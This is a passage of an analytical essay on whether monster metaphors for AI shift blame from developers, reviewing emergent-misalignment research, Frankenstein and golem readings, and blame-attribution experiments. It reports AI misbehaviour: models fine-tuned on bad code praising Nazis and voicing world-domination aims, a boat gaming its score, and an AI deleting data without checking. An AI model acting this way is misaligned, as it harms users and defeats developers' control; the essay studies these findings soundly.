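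Emergent misalignment is therefore a good example of emergent behavior, but it is less mysterious than it was in early 2025. Betley's team chose the bad code but did not design the villainous behavior that resulted. The method of Li and colleagues can predict which questions will go badly, but only for someone who knows the training data and what to look for, and in early 2025 nobody was looking. A developer who fine-tunes a model on faulty answers today can hardly claim to be astonished if it behaves badly.

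### The shoggoth and its mask

More than two years before these experiments, TetraspaceWest drew two shoggoths, one representing the raw model and the other representing the same model with fine-tuning as its mask. O'Toole reads the mask as only "a superficial alteration" that lets the creature pretend to care about people.

The drawing correctly suggests that little further training is needed to displace the polite assistant. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples of bad code was enough to bring out behavior that the earlier fine-tuning had covered up. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that fine-tuning uses many orders of magnitude less data than the original training. He thinks the result supports a growing suspicion that all present methods of alignment are "highly superficial".

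But the poisoned muffins, praise for the Nazis and dreams of world domination that came out are stock human villainy, not something alien. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behavior to show familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They report that assistants early in fine-tuning sometimes say they want to take over the world and make paperclips, a standard plot in stories about AI. Monster stories in the training data can therefore shape the behavior that people then describe with monster images. Developers have some control over this, and Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data.

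The drawing also suggests that there is one being behind the mask, but the evidence for that is thin. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a shoggoth that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other end, it is more like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats in a bare line of text, outside the usual chat format, it treated the line as part of a computer file and wrote more of the file. This looks like text prediction and shows no sign of scheming.

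Another test is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between an easy probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). Although the model was completing the user's sentence rather than replying as the assistant, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, the version of the model from before fine-tuning usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal odds. Fine-tuning had evidently changed more than what the model writes as the assistant, which the image of a mask does not capture. Marks and colleagues do not think that such findings settle the question, and they accept that heavier fine-tuning could one day produce aims that belong to no character.

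They also sketch a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism picks the character to present. If a company trained its assistant to keep users engaged, the system might learn to try one character after another until the user stayed, even though none of the characters had that goal. The "creature" would then have the goal the company had rewarded.

Part of the trouble is that "alien" has several meanings. Those listed in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) include a mind that arises by a process unlike biological thought and an agent whose goals are inscrutable. A language model clearly fits the first, but the second is only a hypothesis. The shoggoth image makes it easy to confuse the two. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the image is more an insult than a description. It still places the model at the bottom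 of a human scale, though a model can no more be cold-hearted than an atom can be hot.

### The decision to release

Critics can accept all these experiments and still hold that releasing an unpredictable system is a decision. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no goals or values, that fine-tuning only constrains what they produce, and that responsibility stays within human society. The denial of goals is debatable, since the boat did pursue points, at least in its behavior. But the claim about responsibility doesn't depend on that denial, because people decide when to release a model whether or not it has goals.

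Clark's speech supports much of the critics' case. He says that the industry is "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", and that in 2025 its leading laboratories spent tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure to train them. He was unsettled by the awareness in a model that his own company had just put on sale. Anthropic concedes in *Persona vectors* that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science".

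The defenders reply that they also hold developers responsible. Clark calls the creature one "of our own creation" and says he feels a lot of responsibility for his and his company's part in it. He wants people who worry about jobs to "force us to share economic data", people who worry about mental health and child safety to force companies like his to monitor for harm and share what they find, and people who worry about misaligned systems to force them to publish details. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that voluntary steps will not be enough and that governments will have to impose some rules on everyone.

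As an answer to the charge of hiding the company, this is convincing. Clark uses the word "creature" and names his own firm as its maker in the same speech. But his demands are modest next to his fear. All of them concern information, none would hold back a model whose behavior its developer cannot explain, and Anthropic could publish most of it without anyone forcing it to. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to take the decision away from the companies altogether, draw the conclusion that the image seems to call for. (Some critics also think that the fear serves Anthropic's interests, which is a separate charge.)

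### "Creature" or "unpredictable machine"?

Calling AI an "unpredictable machine" would be enough to support Clark's demands. He all but concedes this in his preamble, where he fears a process that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether or not it is conscious. He makes the choice look starker than it is by contrasting the creature with a "simple and predictable" machine, when machines can be unpredictable too.

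Still, the boat went after points steadily and skillfully, whereas "unpredictable machine" brings to mind a faulty boiler, which fails at random and in one place. If a designer had blocked off that lagoon, the boat might have circled in another. A system that searches for ways to score requires different precautions from one that merely breaks down.

Emergent misalignment is a better test, because thinking of the model as a machine and thinking of it as a character lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks of a machine would expect training on bad code to produce bad code and nothing more. If they thought of a character instead, they would expect the badness to spread to other behavior, and would guess that it won't spread if the user asks for the bad code. Both of the character-based predictions were correct. But they came from imagining a person with a character, and neither the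 golem nor the shoggoth would have led anyone to guess that asking matters. Li and colleagues also predict a good deal of the pattern from distances between prompts, without using the idea of a character.

The word "creature" also implies a single being with a lasting will, and the evidence for this implication is the weakest. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the misaligned models are "not coherent". The same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, asks whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Only a system that fails in the first way would behave much like a creature. Until the answer is clearer, it is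 safer to speak of a machine that finds its own ways to get a high score and can carry bad habits from one task to another. This description is clumsier than "creature", but it prompts readers to ask who chose the score.

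## The view that monster stories accuse the maker

Some readers of the old stories think both camps have misremembered them. On this view, creature images hide the maker only from people who don't know the whole plot. Garzón worries that the monster distracts us from its maker, but Victor Frankenstein narrates most of the novel, and much of his account is evidence against him.

### What Victor does and how he excuses it

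On the title page of *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Shelley quotes Adam's complaint to God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Victor works on his creature for nearly two years. On the night it comes to life, he is "unable to endure the aspect of the being" he has created and leaves the room. When the creature comes to his bedside and holds out a hand, Victor runs down the stairs. He later finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He doesn't look for the creature or warn anyone about it.

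Victor and the creature first speak on a glacier in the Alps, where the creature tells him, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you". By then it has killed Victor's young brother William, and a court has sent the family's servant Justine to her death for the murder. Victor sat through her trial sure that she was innocent. He says it would decide whether "the result of my curiosity and lawless devices" would kill two people. He said nothing about the creature because he thought the court would take the truth for the ravings of a madman. This silence is worse than his flight from the laboratory, because he fled in a moment of panic but had weeks or months to tell somebody what he had made.

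Other passages complicate the case against Victor Frankenstein, because the creature makes its own choices. It kills William on learning that he is a Frankenstein, then frames Justine by planting a portrait on her. At the end it confesses, "I have murdered the lovely and the helpless", though it also asks, "Am I to be thought the only criminal". The question is fair, because a family it had secretly helped drove it away, and a man shot it after it had pulled a girl out of a river. Physics World argues that details like these rule out reading the novel as a lesson about bad parents. The creature's brain is normal, as far as Shelley tells us, and the creature blames its wickedness on the misery of being an outcast.

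But these complications don't carry over well to AI. Shelley's creature can deserve blame because it reads Milton, argues about justice and feels remorse, but there is little reason to think that a language model can. If the creature could not be blamed either, more of the guilt would fall on the humans, Victor above all. Someone who uses the creature as an image for AI may also treat the AI as guilty.

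Victor is also a poor judge of himself. At one point he says that he was the true murderer, "not in deed, but in effect". On his deathbed he says of his past conduct, "nor do I find it blameable". He explains that he made the creature in a fit of enthusiasm and owed it some happiness, but that he owed more to his fellow humans.

That last excuse refers to the one occasion when Victor thinks ahead. The creature has asked for a companion, and Victor has agreed and begun the work. Before finishing, he considers the consequences, which he never did when making the first creature. The second creature might refuse to keep a promise that the first made for her, or the pair might have children who would threaten the human race. He tears the body apart, and the first creature takes revenge by killing his closest friend and his bride. Readers still argue over whether Victor was right to destroy the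 second creature.

### Staying with what you made

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, gave the best-known modern version of the argument in *Love Your Monsters* (2011), an essay about environmental politics. Latour points out that people now call the monster Frankenstein, and he thinks they also misunderstand what its maker did wrong. He thinks Victor Frankenstein's crime was "that he abandoned the creature to itself". The creature was, by its own account, good at first, and it turned to crime after Victor fled.

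Latour applies this to unintended consequences, which he regards as a normal part of any action. Inventors therefore can't treat them as a scandal or as somebody else's business. He reads the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain, in the same way: "unexpected consequences are attached to their initiators". Opponents of the principle replied that if people had to answer for the unexpected, nobody would dare to do anything. Latour answers that inventors have a duty to keep caring for what they make, and that the principle doesn't require them to abstain from making it. If he is right, a developer who says that nobody could have foreseen a model's behavior is still responsible for it and has all the more reason to keep watching the model.

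Dov Greenbaum, a law professor, and Mark Gerstein, who teaches biomedical informatics at Yale, apply this to AI in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* (2025). They sum up Shelley's lesson as "don't walk away from what you create" and compare AI models with medicines. A drug company can't know every effect of a drug in advance, so regulators make it run trials before selling the drug and report bad reactions afterwards. Such monitoring revealed that Vioxx, an arthritis drug prescribed to more than 80 million people, doubled the risk of heart attacks. For AI, Greenbaum and Gerstein want standards for training data, tests before high-stakes use, and monitoring afterwards. Oversight would tighten as a system's error rate rose, up to withdrawal from the market.

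This is a sensible program, but it doesn't quite match their reading of the novel. They write that the choice between good and bad outcomes comes after creation, not before. Yet rules about training data apply while a company is still making the model, and the tests come before release. They also assume that companies will build advanced AI, whereas Victor reconsiders whether to create at all when he destroys the second creature. An essay in The New Atlantis starts from Latour's reading and criticizes scientists and ethicists for ignoring or even inverting the novel's moral teachings.

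Greenbaum and Gerstein's opening example also fits this view poorly. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because AI had made up 21 of the 23 cases in a brief. The lawyer was the system's user, neither its maker nor its victim, and has no counterpart in Shelley's plot.

Greely, who writes about law and the biosciences, distinguishes two Frankenstein stories. In the novel, Victor fails in his duties of care. In an 1823 stage version, *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, he claims powers that belong to God. Greely thinks we should mainly follow the novel, while remembering how strongly the other story appeals to the public. Both stories accuse Victor, but they have different implications for AI developers. A developer guilty of neglect could put things right by monitoring its model properly, but if the fault is presumption, it should never have trained the model at all.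 Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the research, are closer to the stage version.

### The golem and the little person inside

Golem stories support this view less than their reputation suggests. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, published in The New Atlantis, notes that the early modern tales very rarely involve any difficulty controlling the golem. The familiar story of Rabbi Loew in Prague took its full form only in the twentieth century.

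One older tale fits, though it supports a different conclusion from Latour's. The rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, known as the Chacham Tzvi, told of a golem that scratched its maker's face. An essay in Sapir (2023), a Jewish journal, observes that the maker hadn't exactly got the procedure wrong. He could not make a golem without the name of God, which nobody can control. So the method itself was dangerous, and no later care could have removed the danger. Such a maker is responsible for choosing the method at all. The tale is a closer parallel to a company that grows a model it can't fully understand than anything in Shelley, whose creature might have turned out well with better care.

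In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, describes the "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside a robot or program. He says that governments and businesses are behind the program, so the laws of robotics should bind them and not the robots.

Balkin says this even though he doesn't think the machines are predictable. A year earlier, in *The Path of Robotics Law*, he had called their behavior "emergent" and said that this made it hard to divide responsibility among the humans. He compares algorithmic harm to pollution, in which a business makes other people bear the costs of its activities. A factory can pollute a river without any ill will, so his proposed solution doesn't depend on finding a villain. Balkin's argument shows that one can accept emergent behavior and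 still hold the company responsible, without using a monster metaphor.

### The company as the monster

Another version of the argument casts the company, rather than the machine, as the monster. The idea is at least as old as Frank Bellew's cartoon "The American Frankenstein" (1873), which Atkinson places at the front of a dissertation on the history of corporate personhood. The golem has also stood for the company. Ashkenazi ruled that a golem was not a human being and could not count towards the quorum for prayer. Sherwin, in a book reviewed in The Forward's *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas*, takes this ruling as a model for corporations and argues that the law need not treat them as persons.

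The most famous use comes from a 1933 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Florida tax that rose with the number of stores in a chain. In *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), Brandeis described how giant corporations had put the work of huge numbers of employees and the savings of huge numbers of investors under "the control of a few men". He called this the "Frankenstein monster which States have created by their corporation laws".

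Brandeis's monster is the corporation, and its maker is the state. The states wrote the laws that let corporations grow, so they may still tax and limit them. Brandeis also draws attention to the few men who run the corporations. Applied to AI, his picture would make the legislature answerable for what it lets a developer become, while the developer's executives would remain answerable for what they do with the company.

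The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go much further in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), an essay for The Economist. They say that monsters of the kind people fear AI will bring have already existed for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. Each condenses more human knowledge than one person could hold into something usable, such as a price or a category on a form. A language model does the same with the writing on the internet. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi calls the models "recent and still-minor members" of this family.

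Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI to the market is a good corrective to the notion that AI is wholly alien. As an account of responsibility it is worse than Brandeis's, because nobody made the market. Lovecraft's shoggoths had makers, as Farrell and Shalizi mention, but nobody plays that part in their comparison. A reader who accepts it may conclude that the system is to blame, and a system can't appear in court or resign. *AI as Social Technology*, their later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds the people who wrote the texts that the model learned from, but not the people who decided to release it.

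Clive Hamilton, an Australian ethicist, had already objected to Latour on similar grounds. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, he rewrites the plot so that Victor is only an anxious assistant. The real creator is a professor, Waldman, who stays in the laboratory, delights in his monster and clones more of them to gain control of the world. Hamilton says environmentalists know that the enemy is "not Frankenfoods but Monsanto". His version fits an industry of large companies better than the tale of a lone student who runs away. AI developers stay with their models, selling them and going on to train bigger ones. If Hamilton is right, they can easily accept the advice "don't walk away", since they never meant to. But blaming Monsanto doesn't identify which of its managers decided what, and blaming a company restores responsibility only as far as it leads to someone who could have acted differently.

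### Do people who use the image mention the maker?

The maker in the original story supports this view only if writers who borrow the monster also include him, and some do. Skidelsky's *FrankenTech* (2023) begins with Victor building the monster, then turns to generative AI. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* names Musk and compares his plans to colonize other planets with Victor's flight from the laboratory. Clark says that the creature is "of our own creation".

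Others mention only the monster. The introduction to WBUR's radio discussion of the novel, *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), described the world as "grappling with a new unpredictable creation", which implies a creator but doesn't mention one. TetraspaceWest's drawing leaves out both Lovecraft's Elder Things and the OpenAI staff who did the training.

However, half remembering the story can also count against the maker. Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* (2025) drops most of the creature's murders and, as Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* complains, makes Victor responsible for all the creature's crimes. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) quotes the trailer's slogan, "Only monsters play God". Someone who knows only the film may think Victor guiltier than he is in Shelley's novel.

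Designers of machine learning have applied the monster metaphor to their own work, where the maker can't be left out of the story. At an early workshop on systems to support students' mental health, they used it to raise questions about what they might build, before anyone had been harmed.

Writing about AI can also leave out the people responsible without using a monster metaphor. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's safety framework for treating a model's ability to copy itself as the same concern whether someone ordered the copying or the model began it unprompted. In the paper's words, the person who gives the order "disappears into the model". The framework is written in dry technical prose, so a metaphor can't have caused the omission.

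Examples like these can't show which use is typical. That would require a large sample of news reports, speeches and policy documents about AI. Coders would record whether each passage with a creature image names a developer or deployer, and whether it mentions anything that company decided. They would do the same for passages about the same events without a creature image. The comparison is needed because a low rate among monster passages, such as 40 in 100 naming the company, wouldn't count against the image if only 35 in 100 plain passages did so. Coders should also count each kind of creature separately, since a demon has no maker to mention.

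No such count appears to exist. Researchers have collected the metaphors people use for ChatGPT and other platforms, but they did so to compare them with the metaphors the platforms' designs suggest. The claim that monster stories accuse the maker is well supported as a reading of Shelley, but without a count it remains unproven as a description of how people talk about AI.

### Where the three views part

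The critics, the defenders of the word "creature" and the readers of Shelley agree more than their tone suggests, since hardly any of them would excuse a developer. They differ, first, over whether wording shifts blame, which experiments can test. The critics say it does, Clark sees no conflict between calling a model a creature and naming his own company as its maker, and the readers of Shelley would expect the effect to depend on how much of the plot an audience knows.

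Critics and defenders of AI developers also disagree about how far harmful behavior traces back to decisions. Critics attribute a bad output to the choice of data, tests and release date, while defenders point out that training produced something nobody had specified. Resolving this disagreement requires examining each incident, with records of who knew what.

The third disagreement is about whether unpredictability excuses a developer or counts against it. Latour thinks it adds to the maker's duties. Similarly, people who keep wild animals must by law pay for the harm the animals do, even if they were careful. A company can reply that it is unfair to punish anyone for what no reasonable person could have expected. The question is who should pay for unexpected harm, so better evidence about wording or training won't settle it.

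## Does the wording change whom people blame?

Grammar can affect how much people blame someone for an accident. In 2010 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave participants an account of a fire at a dinner table. Some read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". Both groups could work out that Mrs. Smith had knocked it over, but those who read the first version blamed her more and wanted her to pay more. Tonković and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result. Critics such as Ball, who say that humanlike wording lets AI companies avoid responsibility, expect a similar effect when "the AI" replaces the company in a sentence.

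"The candle toppled" leaves out Mrs. Smith without giving readers anyone else to blame, whereas "The AI recommended" leaves out the company and offers the AI as a culprit. Readers might shift blame from the company to the AI, or they might blame the AI and still blame the company just as much. Experimenters have fairly often found that people blame a humanlike AI, but they have had much more trouble showing that people then blame the company less.

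### "Dr. AI" makes an error

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with a story about a medical chatbot. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I., which recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people ended up in the hospital and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version began with the company creating the model and described the recommendation as "generated by" the model. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale from 1 to 100. Petersen and Almor used the answers of 122 of the 157 students, those who finished the study and could retell the story well enough.

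Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording led participants at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible, but the averages don't show this. Students who read the agentive version gave the company 72 points and the others gave it 69, a small difference in the opposite direction. They gave the AI 50 and 49, respectively. The two groups had only 57 and 65 members and their ratings varied widely, so the margin of error on the three-point difference is about eight points either way, which is compatible with a modest shift in either direction.

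The effect appears in a regression, a statistical model that here also accounted for how much experience with AI each student reported. Petersen and Almor had good reason to prefer it, because the ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, which makes an average a poor summary. Students held the company less responsible when the wording was agentive (p = 0.036, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the effect was stronger among those with more AI experience. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when the wording was agentive, but those with more experience did not.

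The company result is hard to interpret. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, the coefficient for wording alone usually describes readers with one level of experience, here probably none, rather than the average reader. If Petersen and Almor coded the wording the same way in both models, the signs of the published coefficients also imply that agentive wording led complete novices to hold the company more responsible and more experienced readers to hold it less responsible. That would fit the averages better than it fits their conclusion.

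The AI's share of the blame varied far more with students' experience than with the wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI 60 points on average, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. The averages for the two wordings differed by less than one point. Even the "more experienced" students were not experts, however. The average self-rating was 20 out of 100, and the most common answer was 0.

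### Does the company lose what the AI gains?

Minjoo Joo, a social psychologist in Seoul, tested a much bigger change than grammar in one of the three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In that study, 163 people read about an AI that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status people at the front of the line for COVID-19 vaccines. Some were told that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read only about "an artificial intelligence". Participants blamed Tay more than the nameless system, but they didn't blame the company any less. Blame for the humans was higher when the AI was Tay, though not by enough to rule out chance.

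In another of Joo's experiments, the company did benefit. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old, and one version described the AI as Tony, a fun-loving guy who plays the guitar. Tony got more blame than the plain AI, and the company got less. The results probably differ because the two experiments measured blame differently. For Tony, participants had to divide exactly 100% of the responsibility among the AI and the humans involved, so blaming Tony more meant blaming someone else less. For Tay, they rated each party separately on a seven-point scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the company less.

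Joo urges caution for this reason, and the statistical evidence is also weak. The fall in the company's share was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts a change in one direction and ignores the other. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The company still received more blame than the AI, even when the AI played the guitar.

The two answer formats suit different situations. A newspaper reader can be angry with any number of parties, but a jury dividing up a fixed loss works under something like Joo's 100% rule, so blaming a humanlike AI could reduce someone else's share of the blame.

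An older experiment found that the wording shifted blame towards the maker. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that a French art collective had produced with AI, for $432,500. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed a similar story to roughly 320 people. Some versions described the AI as an artist's tool, and others described it as an artist. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

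When the AI was described as an agent, participants assigned more responsibility to it and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist who had used it to make the picture. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, they also assigned a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist. The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes.

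The artist in this story is close to a user or a deployer, and the technologist is closer to a developer. So describing the AI as an agent shifted blame from the person who used it to the person who built it. That fits a reading of Shelley's Frankenstein in which the maker is responsible for the monster. But this is only one experiment, about art, in which the maker was a person and the worst outcome was a fine. Without further evidence, I would not expect a jury in an injury case to behave the same way.

 

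In *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello and colleagues, 2026), 430 people read six descriptions of a home assistant that did good and bad things. The assistant had many, few or no humanlike traits. Participants blamed the AI more when it was more humanlike. Those who held the AI more responsible also tended to hold the company less responsible, with a correlation of -0.68, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Mello and colleagues call this "strong evidence for responsibility displacement".

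The correlation is strong evidence about how participants differ from one another, but the displacement claim is about what happens when the description changes. Suppose half of all readers think machines can be culprits and give the AI 60 points and the company 20, while the other half give the AI 10 and the company 70. The correlation is then a perfect -1. But if both types of reader are equally common in the humanlike group and the plain group, the company averages 45 points in each, so the wording has not shifted any blame.

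To show a shift, researchers have to compare the company's average rating between the versions. The abstract reports this comparison for the AI but not for the company. The meaning of the correlation also depends on how people gave their answers. If they had to divide a fixed total between two parties, the correlation would be exactly -1 whatever they believed. If the shares have equal variance and every pair is equally correlated, the correlation is -0.5 with three parties and -0.33 with four. If people could rate each party independently, a correlation of -0.68 would be more interesting, because it would mean that many people treat blame as a choice between the machine and its maker. Even then, it would not show that a humanlike description had led anyone to shift blame from one to the other.

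### Rewriting the background reading

Most people first see machines described as thinking in general articles, long before they hear about a particular accident. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such articles. Participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on YouTube or Amazon. Hou and colleagues had edited the excerpts into an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. In the anthropomorphic version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The plain version of the recommendation text also named the companies as the ones influencing what people buy, as the critics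 ask writers to do.

Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a series of small and large harms, both before and after reading. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Hou and colleagues analyzed 815 responses, 718 of them from people who had read one of the edited texts, and found no sign that humanlike wording changed the rankings.

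Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish "there is no effect" from "we failed to find one". A Bayes factor divides the probability of the results under one hypothesis by their probability under a rival. A factor of 5 for no effect means that the results were five times as likely if wording makes no difference as they were if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers assumed. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence, and anything between a third and 3 is inconclusive. How sure someone should be after seeing the factor also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should be about 83% sure that there is no effect after a factor of 5. The factor also depends on the assumed size of the effect, so they repeated the analysis with other sizes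 and got much the same answers.

With both technologies pooled, the factors favored no effect on any of the three rankings. For the texts on language models alone, they still favored no effect on the developer's ranking but were inconclusive for the user and the AI. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024) had reported a similar result for trust. In that study, 954 people read humanlike or plain descriptions of made-up products, and overall they did not trust the products more when the descriptions were humanlike. Bender and Zukerman, who co-wrote the paper, want people to stop using such language, so a wish to defend it cannot explain the result.

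However, a reader could shift a good deal of blame from the developer to the AI without changing how they rank them. Hou and colleagues also combined the developer and the deployer into a single choice. They varied only the background reading and described the accidents in the same words to everyone, whereas Petersen and Almor varied the description of the accident. Both results could therefore hold. Years of loose talk about machines that think might have little effect on blame, while a headline about a particular accident has more. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that the effects of repeated exposure add up.

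A separate group of 97 people read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a passage that compares its power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). But their ranking of developers' responsibility seems not to have changed. The factor in favor of no change was 3.27, just above the usual threshold of 3, so a person who initially thought both outcomes equally likely should now be about 77% sure that the ranking stayed the same.

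Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using frightening imagery, though not very close, and it suggests that people can become alarmed about AI without forgetting who makes it. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for these readers and asked about different accidents before and after, so a difference between the accidents could hide a real shift. A warning about nuclear-scale danger also differs from a monster story because it tells people to be afraid of AI without asking them to picture a creature.

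### When the AI can't take the blame

A court can't order a language model to pay damages, so if jurors blame the model, that blame can affect a verdict only if they shift it to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes by asking 199 American mock jurors to judge two of four accidents each. In one accident, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, it leaked an author's manuscript.

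The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Among the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both accidents, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. Nguyen and colleagues then told all the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

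How much leaks depends on where the share ought to have gone. Three jurors in the manuscript case happened to start with the same division of fault, which makes the problem easy to see:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer takes over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
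| What one juror then chose | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| What another chose | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| What the last one chose | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

In Nguyen and colleagues' absolute reference, the deployer takes over the AI's share. The proportional reference divides each remaining share by 85, the total without the AI, and multiplies by 100. The juror who chose 10 for the victim, 55 for the deployer and 35 for the user leaked nothing by either reference. The one who chose 12, 47 and 41 leaked eight points by the absolute reference, two to the victim and six to the user, but none by the proportional one apart from rounding. The juror who chose 25, 30 and 45 leaked by both. That juror gave the deployer less fault than at the start, even though the AI's share also had to be reassigned. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of fault, the deduction would have risen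 from $10,000 to $25,000.

Across all verdicts that gave the AI some fault, blame leaked in 73% (71 of 97) by the absolute reference and 27% (26 of 95) by the proportional one. The proportional count leaves out two verdicts that gave the AI all the fault, because no one else had a share to scale up.

The higher figure assumes that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, a view that reasonable jurors could hold or reject. In two of the four accidents, which produced 25 of the 97 verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately wrote the deployer as having done nothing to cause the harm. A juror who kept the deployer's share at zero in those cases could be following the facts of the story. The 27% is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people see the other parties. Even this figure may be too high, because people who divide fault twice will give somewhat different answers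 anyway, and Nguyen and colleagues had no group that repeated the task with the AI still in it.

One juror responded as the critics would hope, explaining, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden".

Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their experiment can't show that creature images or humanlike language caused any of this. They asked the jurors how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The answers were barely related to how much the jurors blamed the AI. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, both too small to distinguish from zero. Joo found stronger correlations, above 0.36, but asked about the mind of the AI in the story. People who already blamed that AI may also have been more willing to see intentions in it.

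These weak correlations are a problem for the theory that humanlike language leads people to see a mind in the machine and then to blame that mind. The first step looks sound. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of under five minutes. People who saw language models presented as companions rated the models' mental capacities at 2.76 out of 7, against 2.40 for everyone else, and a second experiment with 604 people confirmed the effect. But the difference is only about a third of a point, and if seeing a mind hardly affects blame, a difference that small will change blame very little.

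The jurors' explanations suggest that they could blame the AI for what it did without imagining that it felt anything. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

### Blame as a fault report

People who blame an AI don't seem to have worked out what the consequences should be. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews studies in which participants said they wanted AI systems punished for causing harm. Most of them refused to grant the systems any assets or independence, which a punishment such as a fine would require, and they doubted that punishment would deter the AI. In another study in the review, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout of a computer program that had cheated them, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues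 worry that victims may feel cheated if a court punishes only the developer. That is possible, but people who want to retaliate against a machine can also want its maker punished.

Killoran and Park (2026) think, in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, that scholars have been too quick to dismiss such blame as scapegoating. They agree that an AI can't be responsible, but propose treating complaints about it as a signal of where a system of people and software failed. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" may be pointing to a lack of transparency. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the deployer has taken too much authority away from people. "It should never allow that to happen" marks a breach of a moral or safety standard, which may go back to design, training or deployment.

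Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who died alleged that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it while knowing it was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. In Killoran and Park's view, a family that blames the algorithm gives investigators a place to start. Investigators can ask who chose the tool, what those people knew about its error rate, and whether a reviewer could overrule it.

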